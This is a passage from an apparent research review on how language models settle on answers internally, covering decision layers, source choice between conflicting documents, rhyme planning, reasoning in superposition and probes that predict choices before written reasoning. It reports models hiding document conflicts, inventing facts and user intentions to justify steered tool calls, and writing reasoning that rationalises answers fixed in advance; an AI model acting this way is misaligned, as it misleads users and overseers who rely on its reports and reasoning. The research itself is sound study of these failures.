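| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

For each model, the layer was the same on the other datasets, except on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it was 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama did not change the layer, except for Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from 23 to 18. Giving the two models three or five options did not change it either.

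Every such curve has a steepest drop somewhere, so the definition would pick out a layer even if the answer emerged slowly. The size of the drop is therefore what matters, and in Qwen it is striking, because after one layer the final letter was ahead on all but one of the 100 questions. In Llama, the mean and spread of the ranks imply that another letter was still ahead on roughly a third of the questions at layer 18, and accuracy rose by another 17 points in the remaining layers. Layer 18 therefore isn't the point of commitment in Llama. This also undermines Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's suggestion that Llama could lose the last 43.75% of its layers and keep competitive accuracy.

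Even in Qwen, the measurement shows when a letter becomes readable at the last position, and the model may have chosen an option earlier. Before layer 25 the letters were near chance level, as the two-stage account predicts, because the winner would still be represented only as a position or as marks elsewhere in the prompt. The hard decision layer may only be where attention heads bring in the letter. Results with Roman numerals fit this interpretation. On a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy after layer 25 was 70% with letters and 57% with Roman numerals, but its final accuracy was 72% with letters and 77% with Roman numerals. The less common labels took longer to appear but didn't make the final answers worse.

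The logit lens can also miss information that earlier layers hold in a different form. The researchers tracked only the plain labels, not variants such as "b" or "second". They didn't alter any hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show that layer 25 causes the decision or that a change after it would come too late.

### Abrupt or gradual

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 open models using intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of points. Points along a curved wire have three coordinates each, but an intrinsic dimension of one. They collected the vectors at the last position for many questions and estimated the intrinsic dimension of this set at each layer.

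One of the estimators compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In *d* dimensions, the share of points whose second neighbour is more than *μ* times as far away as the first is *μ<sup>−d</sup>*. For example, if the second neighbour is more than twice as far away for half the points, *d* is 1, and if it is for a quarter of them, *d* is 2. Most of the estimates fell between 5 and 37, although the vectors had between 768 and 4,096 numbers.

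Besides attention, a layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and adds its output to the hidden state. The intrinsic dimension of the MLP outputs typically rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the steepest rise in logit-lens accuracy always came after this peak. The dimension of the hidden states changed more smoothly. On arithmetic questions without listed options, the transitions were more gradual. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi call the link between the peak and the decision correlational, and they changed nothing inside the models to test it.

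The two papers can both be right, because ranks and accuracy can make a gradual change look sudden. If Sakura's lead over Bellini in the lens grows steadily from −1 to +1 over ten layers, the top-ranked restaurant still changes in a single layer. A gradual change wouldn't easily explain Qwen's results, though. If the lead crossed zero at a different layer for each question, the average over 100 questions would change slowly, but Qwen's average falls from 2.42 to 1.01 in one step. Something that happens at the same depth for nearly every question, such as the arrival of the letter, would produce this pattern.

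Experiments with several languages also separate the choice of an answer from its expression. In *From Representation to Choice*, Bhatt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice questions in different languages. The hidden states were highly similar across languages, with subtle differences emerging as the decision moved through the layers. The paper describes answer selection as a stepwise trajectory rather than a single switch. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that models make key choices of meaning in a representation close to English, even when the prompt and answer are in another language. It also showed that the output language of a fact can be changed without changing the answer.

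The evidence suggests that the answer builds up gradually in the hidden states and that, in some models, the answer label appears suddenly. It doesn't support the claim that all models have a single decision layer, and nobody has shown that the build-up is a comparison of options.

### Choosing between two documents without saying so

A model that searches the web may find one page stating that Sakura is open tonight and another stating that it is closed. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) studied this kind of conflict in two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B. Each question came with two documents that supported incompatible answers. In one example, the first document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985, and Qwen answered 1985 as if there were no dispute. The answers were short sentences, so they took several forward passes, but the models wrote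 no reasoning first.

The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for answers taken from document 1 from the mean for answers taken from document 2. In Qwen, the best version used layer 13 and averaged over the tokens where the answer appears. A randomly chosen document-2 answer scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen document-1 answer 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the documents, the accuracy hardly changed and the sign of the score followed the position of the document that the model used, so the direction doesn't just identify particular answers or the truth.

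For steering, Assefa and Cho used 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders. They added the direction at the end of the prompt and around the start of the answer.

| Steering in Qwen | Answers from document 2 | Switches in the intended direction | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – | – |
| Towards document 2 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| Towards document 1 | 32.2% | 35 | 1 |

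Random directions of comparable size left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. This is good evidence that the direction affects which document Qwen uses. Steering had much less effect on Gemma. It switched the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction, and changed the wording more often than the source.

It is less clear than the title suggests that the model commits before it answers. In Qwen, the signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the start of the reply than around the answer, so it partly reflects a choice the model is already writing down. In a small follow-up on 30 questions, a lens comparison of the two answers' first tokens began to favour one of them at a median layer of 4.5. A signal from selected MLP neurons that feed the layer-13 direction appeared at layer 11. Assefa and Cho therefore describe the neuron signal as a later trace of commitment,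 not the place where the preference begins.

Those neurons also had a larger signal when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or the model had only one. The difference remained for questions the model couldn't answer from memory. Some information about the rival document therefore affected the computation, even when the answer didn't mention that document.

Telling Qwen to describe any disagreement helped somewhat, but it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. Before the reply began, layer 17 best predicted whether Qwen would mention the conflict, though less accurately than the model's choice of source could be predicted. The researchers then tried steering on 109 answers that had ignored the conflict despite the instruction. Using one direction that favoured disclosure together with another that discouraged picking a side made Qwen mention the conflict in 46 of them.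 So choosing a source and reporting a disagreement seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model, and a one-sided answer is poor evidence that the model registered only one side.

These results don't show why one document won. A model could compare how well each document supports its claim, or it could follow a fixed preference, such as for one publisher, without assessing the documents' contents. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested twelve models from six providers on tasks such as recommending news and selecting research papers, and found that several consistently favoured particular sources.

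### Which tests the results pass

| Test | Multiple-choice questions | Conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Passed in the models tested: losing options have their own states and marks | Partly passed: a rival document changes the signal, but the direction identifies only the chosen one |
| Evaluation | Passed for right and wrong answers, untested for better and worse ones | Not shown |
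| Causation | Passed for the marks in Llama and in the Claude example, more weakly in Qwen | The source direction has an effect in Qwen and a small one in Gemma, but it isn't a value |
| Openness | Not tested | Not tested |

The most important limit for the dinner question is that the probes may not measure how good an option is. They learned from labels that divide options into right and wrong, so a high score could mean only "this is the answer." A stronger test would lower Sakura's reviews in small steps and check whether its score falls with each step, whether Bellini's score stays the same, and whether the answer switches when Sakura's score drops below Bellini's.

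Testing whether the choice is still open would require editing the options at successive layers. A researcher could weaken Sakura's mark at layer 10, then at layer 11 in a fresh run, and so on, and record the last layer at which the answer still changes to Bellini. A random edit of the same size would serve as the control. That last layer would show where the model stops drawing on Sakura's mark, but information already copied to the final position could still change the answer. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the edits at that position before calling any layer the point of commitment.

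## Whether several candidates are held at once before any is written

A multiple-choice prompt supplies the options, so a model has to represent all of them to read the question. Options that the model comes up with itself, before writing any of them, would be more informative. Rhyming verse is a good place to look, because the second line of a couplet has to end with one of a few words, and the model writes that word last.

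### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, the researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it". At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

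When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the ending and the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a", so the planned ending also shaped the middle of the line. The researchers also tried suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" at one token after another. This affected the ending only when they did it at the line break.

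The researchers also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. Without an insertion, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One insertion of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so that feature apparently represents the animal as well as the word.

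In the carrot poem, Haiku had two candidate endings active at once, and the second took over when the researchers suppressed the first. That passes the representation test. It is less clear that the model evaluated the two words. "Rabbit" suits a carrot better than "habit" does, but the graph doesn't show whether this is why the model wrote it. Researchers could test this by starting the couplet with "He saw a cigarette and had to grab it" and checking whether "habit" becomes more active at the line break and ends the second line. The experiments with "green" can't settle this, because the researchers supplied that word and it wasn't one of the model's own candidates.

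Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their feature dictionary may have lacked the relevant features, or the model may not have planned. They call their case studies existence proofs. Such studies show that a mechanism operates in some contexts, but not how common it is.

### A simpler test on 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They define planning as forming an early representation of a word the model will write later (forward planning) and using that representation to choose the words in between (backward planning).

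One experiment used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", with 105 first lines for each written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To steer a model from one family to another, the experimenters added 1.5 times the difference between the two families' mean activations at a single token at the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

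Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model. Except for two that rhymed poorly, the models reached the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should fill in a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, and every model did.

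A second task used questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering the models at the end of the question towards a noun that starts with a consonant made them write "a" more often and "an" less often. Information about the noun must therefore have influenced the article, which the models wrote first. This effect also appeared in all 23 models.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. Their results on the choice between "a" and "an" support a modest version of this claim, in which a model prepares a word or two ahead. The rhyme results are harder to interpret, because the model has to represent the sound of the first line's last word in order to rhyme with it later. Steering at that word may change this representation, and the second line would then rhyme with the altered sound even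 without a plan.

The line break is a better place to test, since it has no sound. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that read from the line break and the word before it while the model writes the second line. In four couplets, they copied the outputs of these heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next-word scores.

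*Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between having information that could support a plan and gathering it at a particular place in the text. It finds that a model can have the information without gathering it this way, and that whether it does depends on its size and architecture. Hanna and Ameisen also set a stricter standard for planning, which requires an internal representation to cause a specific later word or concept and to shape the text before it to fit. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at this. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

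The open-model experiments make it much more plausible that models prepare endings early, but they provide little evidence about whether a model holds several at once. A steering vector for "-ight" is an average over lines that could lead to "light", "night" or "bright". Adding it can change the rhyme whether the model then activates one of these words or several. Of the experiments described here, only the one on Haiku shows alternative endings active at the same time.

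### The route not taken

Path-finding allows a more systematic test because the experimenter can set the number of correct answers. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with the same architecture as GPT-3 Small, to find routes through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. In one example, "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2" were both correct. Every test graph had two correct routes and one decoy that shared no nodes with them. The researchers looked only at questions the model got right, and tested whether its hidden states before the answer contained information about the correct route it was not going to write.

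The hidden states for a whole prompt contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers compressed them with a network called a vector-quantized variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns all the hidden states into one short vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. That entry's number in the list is the prompt's code. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original hidden states from the entry, which forces the codes to keep the main differences between prompts. A second network of the same kind produces a code for each route.

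Mutual information then measures how much the prompt's code *a* reveals about the route's code *b*:

*I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]*

Suppose there are two prompt codes and two route codes, all equally common. If they are unrelated, each combination occurs a quarter of the time, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the mutual information is zero. If the prompt code always determines the route code, the fraction is 2, and with base-2 logarithms the mutual information is one bit, enough to settle a fifty-fifty question. If each prompt code occurs with its usual route code 75% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

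The researchers divided the mutual information for the unused correct route by that for the decoy. They also compared ordinary next-token training with training the model to predict several coming tokens at once.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

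Short routes have four nodes and long ones have six, including the start and the goal. All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contained more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy. The prompt lists the connections for both routes, so storing the prompt alone wouldn't explain the difference. But with next-token training, this difference almost disappeared on long routes, where a model has more to work out.

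The ratio also doesn't show how much information there was. A ratio of 7.6 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.1, or 0.076 against 0.01. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stress that they use mutual information only for comparisons within one experiment, not as a direct measure of planning. The ratio also describes an average over many prompts, so it can't show that the model represented both routes for any particular prompt.

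Even perfect information about the unused route would not show that the model compared the two. Both routes were correct and equally long, so the model had no reason to prefer either. It could have found both and then written the one whose first connection came earlier in the prompt. On short routes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, and the researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. Such a search could find both correct routes without comparing them, and it would miss the decoy.

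A better test of weighing would make one route better than the other and vary the difference between them. If the model weighs the routes, its hidden states should contain a value for each, and changing those values in the hidden states should change the answer. Sion's graphs did have better and worse branches, and there the probe failed to recover the branch that Gemma-4-31B didn't take. The two results are compatible because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models to find routes and summarised the hidden states at every position in the prompt, while Sion examined a single position in a general-purpose model.

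### One vector for a whole search

When a model reasons in writing, it must pick one token at a time, even if several next steps look promising. Some researchers therefore let models reason in vectors. In a continuous chain of thought, the model takes its own last hidden state as its next input, rather than the vector of a chosen token, and repeats this several times before returning to words. The best-known method for training a model to do this is Coconut.

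Because a vector can be a mixture, one vector can represent several candidate solutions at once. Researchers call this reasoning in superposition. Interpretability researchers also use "superposition" in a different sense, to mean packing many concepts into fewer neurons. A model could pack thousands of concepts into its neurons this way and still represent only one possible answer.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can use such mixtures to search a graph. The task is to decide which of two places can be reached from a starting point. Suppose a town has five one-way streets: Hotel to Park, Hotel to Bridge, Park to Museum, Bridge to Sakura, and Station to Bellini. The model must decide which of Sakura and Bellini someone can reach from the hotel.

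In the proof, every place has a vector of length 1, and the dot product of any two different places is zero. After *c* steps, the model's thought vector is

*t<sub>c</sub> = (1 / √n<sub>c</sub>) × (the sum of the vectors of all places reachable within c steps)*

where *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of those places. Dividing by the square root keeps the length at 1. In the example, the search goes like this:

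| Step | Places in the vector | Weight of each | Dot product with Sakura | Dot product with Bellini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hotel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Hotel, Park, Bridge | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Hotel, Park, Bridge, Museum, Sakura | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first layer gathers the start and end of each street at one position in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought vector attends to every street that starts at a place it already contains, and adds the place where that street ends. A final operation removes small weights on other places and makes the remaining weights equal again. The model answers with whichever of the two restaurants has the larger dot product with the thought vector, which here is Sakura, at 0.45 compared with 0.

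A model that reasons in words would have to write either "Park" or "Bridge" at the first step. If it wrote "Park", it would reach a dead end at the museum and have to go back. The mixture avoids this backtracking, so it needs only as many steps as the longest of the shortest routes in the graph. For a written chain of thought in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of places. Nobody has proved that a faster written method is impossible.

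If a model worked exactly like this, it would weigh Sakura against Bellini in the sense used here, because it would score both and the higher score would determine the answer. But it would keep both the park and the bridge and follow every street, so it would never have to weigh one against the other.

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch with Coconut on questions that took three or four steps. The model answered nearly all of them correctly. With written reasoning instead, the same model got about 75% right, and a 12-layer model got 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

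The trained model's attention also resembled the construction. At the second step, the average attention score was 0.03 for connections from unreachable nodes, 0.71 for those from reachable nodes, and 1.72 for those on the path to the answer. The thought vectors were also closest to the nodes on that path, so the mixture was uneven. The extra weight could be a crude evaluation that favors more promising branches. It could also be left over from training, which always showed the model the correct path. But another model, trained on randomly chosen nodes from the edge of the search, developed a similar preference. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

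Surprisingly, training on one correct path per question produces a mixture of several. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, analyses how a simplified version of the model learns. The key quantity is *μ*, which measures how strongly the thought vector responds to a connection that starts from a node it already contains. If *μ* is close to zero, the model can't distinguish relevant connections from irrelevant ones, and if it is very large, small differences between nodes determine the outcome.

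For example, a node with two incoming connections may get a score of 2*μ* and a node with one may get *μ*. After a softmax, the odds between them are *e<sup>μ</sup>* to 1. Their weights are 73% and 27% when *μ* is 1, but about 99.3% and 0.7% when *μ* is 5, so the model would nearly drop the second node just because fewer connections lead to it. In the analysis, *μ* grows at first and then stays bounded, so several nodes keep comparable weights. The proof depends on a simplified form of attention and on orderly token vectors, but the researchers also observed this pattern in their training experiments.

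### When the mixture disappears

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for such mixtures in ordinary language models, in models fine-tuned to reason in vectors, and in small models trained from the start to reason in vectors. They found signs of mixtures only in the last group.

For ordinary models, the researchers used Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. It mixes the vectors of the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the dinner example, the next input would be 0.57 times the vector for "Sakura", plus 0.35 times the vector for "Bellini", plus 0.08 times the vector for "Neither". The researchers ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 500 maths problems with this method. At every 50th step, they replaced the mixture with the vector of its most probable token and compared the hidden states each produced. These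 were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (the maximum is 1).

This shows that Soft Thinking adds little in practice, but it is a weak test of what the model could do with a real mixture. The model usually put nearly all its probability on one token, so the average input was about as mixed as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. Where the mixtures were more even, they tended to combine prepositions or punctuation marks rather than rival ideas.

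The researchers therefore also gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. They measured the entropy of its logit-lens predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. It stayed high in an untrained copy of the model, and checkpoints from Pythia's training show that the drop developed gradually. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that next-token training causes a model to commit to one token in its final layers. That is plausible, but those layers have to predict one token, so low entropy there doesn't show that earlier layers had dropped the alternatives.

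The results for fine-tuned models are more damaging. The researchers trained GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with Coconut on puzzles with invented words. In one puzzle, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, all wugs are blickets, and Rex is a dax, and the model has to say whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. When the researchers removed the thought vectors at test time, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% either way. In GPT-2, "blicket" was ahead from the beginning, whereas in a step-by-step search "wug" should have come first and "blicket" later. The model had apparently found the answer while reading the question and then carried it through the thought vectors.

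In models trained from scratch, the vectors did change from step to step. The correct next node had the highest probability, but wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. Without its thought vectors, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The second figure needs caution because guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. These models had learned to name the first node on the path after one thought vector, the second after two, and so on. With no vectors, the model may have been naming nodes from early in the path, which would count as wrong even if it could have worked out the answer. The drop shows that the output depends on the vectors, but it probably exaggerates how much of the search happens in them.

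The width of the model, meaning how many numbers each hidden state has, mattered more than the number of layers. The researchers compared models with about 15 million parameters each, arranged differently:

| Layers | Numbers per hidden state | Accuracy with thought vectors | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
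| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The deep, narrow models hardly used their thought vectors. This fits the idea that a thought vector holds a mixture of nodes, since a wider vector has more room to keep several nodes distinguishable. It also suggests that models with more layers can do more of the computation in a single forward pass, although their total accuracy was lower.

It is still unclear why fine-tuned models don't develop mixtures. Next-token training can't be the whole reason, because some of the small models first learned to solve the puzzles with written reasoning and still developed mixtures when the researchers switched them to vectors. A pretrained model may find a shortcut before it needs to search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied only the vectors a model feeds back to itself, so their results don't contradict the finding that Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same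 line break.

### The same pattern without the search

Signs of several candidates can also appear in a model that lacks the mechanism supposed to produce them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason in vectors with a control that could not pass a thought vector back to itself. The control followed the same training schedule as Coconut, one of the models that reason in vectors, but received a fixed set of learned "pause" tokens instead of the vectors. All the models started from a pretrained GPT-2.

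Earlier work had treated one pattern in Coconut's vectors as evidence of a search, in which probability is spread over several nodes at first and then concentrates on those that lead to the answer. Aswal and colleagues found this pattern in both Coconut and the control, so it doesn't depend on feeding vectors back. The pattern reversed in another Coconut model that still fed its vectors back but was trained by drawing from other training stages at random 30% of the time.

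They then removed the thought vectors or pause tokens at test time. CODI, in the table below, is another method for compressing written reasoning into vectors.

| Model | Graph puzzles, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed at random | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
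| Pause tokens only | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph puzzles, only the model with mixed stages lost much accuracy. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI depended heavily on their vectors, but the model with mixed stages did better without them.

A model that doesn't need its thought vectors may still use them when they are available. To check this, the researchers ran each model on two questions with different answers and patched the thought vectors from the first run into the second. On the graph puzzles, this did nothing to restore the first run's answer, while patching the hidden states of the prompt restored it strongly. On arithmetic, patching all the thought vectors together had a large effect in CODI and both Coconut models.

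The thought vectors still had some influence on graphs. The researchers found the directions in the vectors to which the answer was most sensitive and amplified them by factors of up to 100. At high strengths, this changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues therefore describe the use of thought vectors as graded, not all-or-nothing. But the patching results are better evidence of what the vectors normally do, because amplification this strong tests them under extreme conditions.

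The results from the two tasks weigh somewhat against the idea that these models compare candidates in their thought vectors. On graphs, the vectors seemed to contain several candidates but barely affected the answer. On arithmetic, they did affect the answer but rarely contained two different intermediate results at once. The models were small and used only six thought vectors, so a larger model might behave differently. They also all started from pretrained models, so the experiments don't test models trained from scratch, for which the evidence of searching in superposition is strongest.

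For those models, one could remove a single candidate from the mixture. In the town example, that would mean subtracting the bridge from the first thought vector and leaving the park. If the model is following both routes, the model should no longer find Sakura. Subtracting the park instead should make no difference, because that street leads only to the museum.

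## Whether the choice is made before the written reasoning

Most models that reason in vectors are research systems, while the assistants people use write their reasoning in words. If an assistant writes out its reasoning about dinner and then replies "Sakura", it may have made that choice before writing the reasoning or reached it through the reasoning.

### Three accounts of what the reasoning does

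Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three accounts of how language models reason. On the text account, the model works out its answer by writing steps down and reading them back. On the hidden-state account, the reasoning happens in the hidden states, and the text is a partial report that only sometimes influences them. On the computation account, reasoning helps because each extra token gives the model another forward pass, and the form of the reasoning hardly matters.

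The three accounts predict different results. Suppose the model writes, "Sakura is half an hour away, but the reviews are worth it." If the text account is right, changing the ending to "but that is too far tonight" should usually change the answer. If the hidden-state account is right, editing hidden states should change the answer more than editing sentences, and a probe should often find the choice before it appears in the text. If the computation account is right, meaningless filler of the same length should help as much as the sentence.

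Some evidence supports each account. The text clearly matters in systems that pass the written steps to a solver program to compute the answer. On some tasks, though, replacing the written reasoning with meaningless tokens keeps much of its benefit. In other experiments, researchers could tell from the hidden states whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant steps. Wang concludes that researchers should study hidden states by default, but calls this a working hypothesis that can fail on particular tasks. Wang concedes that most existing experiments can't distinguish between the accounts, because asking a model to reason changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once.

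A model can also carry a preference forward without writing it down, because attention gives later forward passes access to earlier hidden states as well as to the written text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites studies from 2023 that found models justifying biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning, and larger models ignoring their own reasoning when they answered.

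### Predicting the choice before the first word

*Therefore I am. I Think* gives the most direct evidence for early choices. The researchers studied whether two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They used two sets of test questions, When2Call and one assembled from parts of the BFCL benchmark. A linear probe used the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool.

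The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the model calls a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both question sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

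Some of this success may come from the questions. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and the BFCL set mixes questions that a tool can easily answer with questions that none of the offered tools fit. A probe that detected whether the question and the tools matched would predict the model's behaviour well, even if the model had not yet made a choice. The dip is also ambiguous. A hidden state in the middle of a sentence has to help predict the next word, which may make the choice harder to read there even if the model is no less certain.

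Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed logically from clues about the order of some objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A difference-of-means probe used the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Its AUROC scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic questions, and 14 of the 15 scores on the other three kinds of question were above 0.9.

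The researchers also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer. These are the results for the largest Qwen model they tested, Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
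|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Logic | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |
| Social rules | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Sports | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |

Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In those 18, the models therefore usually did not need the written reasoning to reach the same answer.

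Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out the logic answers while writing, because reasoning helps most on logic and the early probes are weakest there. But a larger gain from reasoning doesn't always go with a weaker probe. Averaged over the five models, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.7 points on logic and 9.4 on sports, yet the sports answers were much easier to read in advance. On logic, the smallest Qwen model gained only 3.4 points from reasoning, and the ellipsis changed none of its 50 answers, but the probe's AUROC was just 0.707. That model could evidently reach the same answers without the reasoning, so a weak probe doesn't show that a model works out its answer while writing.

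### Changing the choice and watching the reasoning follow

*Therefore I am. I Think* tested whether the early signal affects the choice by steering both models. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states before tool calls and before other replies. At the strongest settings, it flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the question set and the direction of steering, though the paper's abstract gives the lower end as 7%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. This is good evidence that the tool-call vector can influence the choice.

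It is weaker evidence that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. The researchers measured the vector before the first word, but they added it while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote. Steering also worked better on Qwen when the model reasoned first:

| Strongest steering of Qwen3-4B | Choices flipped with reasoning | Choices flipped without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
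| When2Call, towards a tool | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from a tool | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, towards a tool | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from a tool | 26% | 20% |

If the reasoning only commented on a choice already made, we would expect the two columns to be similar. They may differ because the vector acts on more tokens in a longer response, or because the steered text itself helps change the answer. Either way, something that happens during the reasoning affects the choice.

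When steered, Qwen often defended the new choice in its reasoning. In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark", but the one available tool could only set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered, its reasoning ended in a call to the volume tool, which set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how such responses differed from the normal ones. They agreed on the type of change in 58 When2Call cases where steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, the main change was that Qwen had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call.

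In other steered responses, the written reasoning went back and forth between the options. This happened in 24 of the 39 agreed cases where steering stopped GLM from calling a tool on BFCL. Many flipped responses were also longer. When steering pushed Qwen into a tool call on When2Call, its reasoning grew from an average of 420 tokens to 735.

When Cox and colleagues steered models away from correct answers, sometimes the model wrote a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned from it. Other times it wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. The written premises can't explain that answer, so the steering must have affected it in some other way. But the researchers steered every token, including those that stated the answer, and they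 acknowledge that the steering vector may have acted directly on those.

In 108 of 200 sampled answers that steering had flipped, a judge model found false premises combined with a conclusion that didn't follow. Random vectors of the same length also flipped some answers, although the probe's direction always worked better. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model in the study, steering had almost no effect beyond that of random vectors, even on anachronisms, where the early AUROC exceeded 0.9. A direction can therefore predict a choice but have little influence on it.

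These experiments show that models can write a justification for a choice someone imposed on them. They don't measure how often models choose first and justify the choice afterward when nobody interferes.

### Interrupting the reasoning

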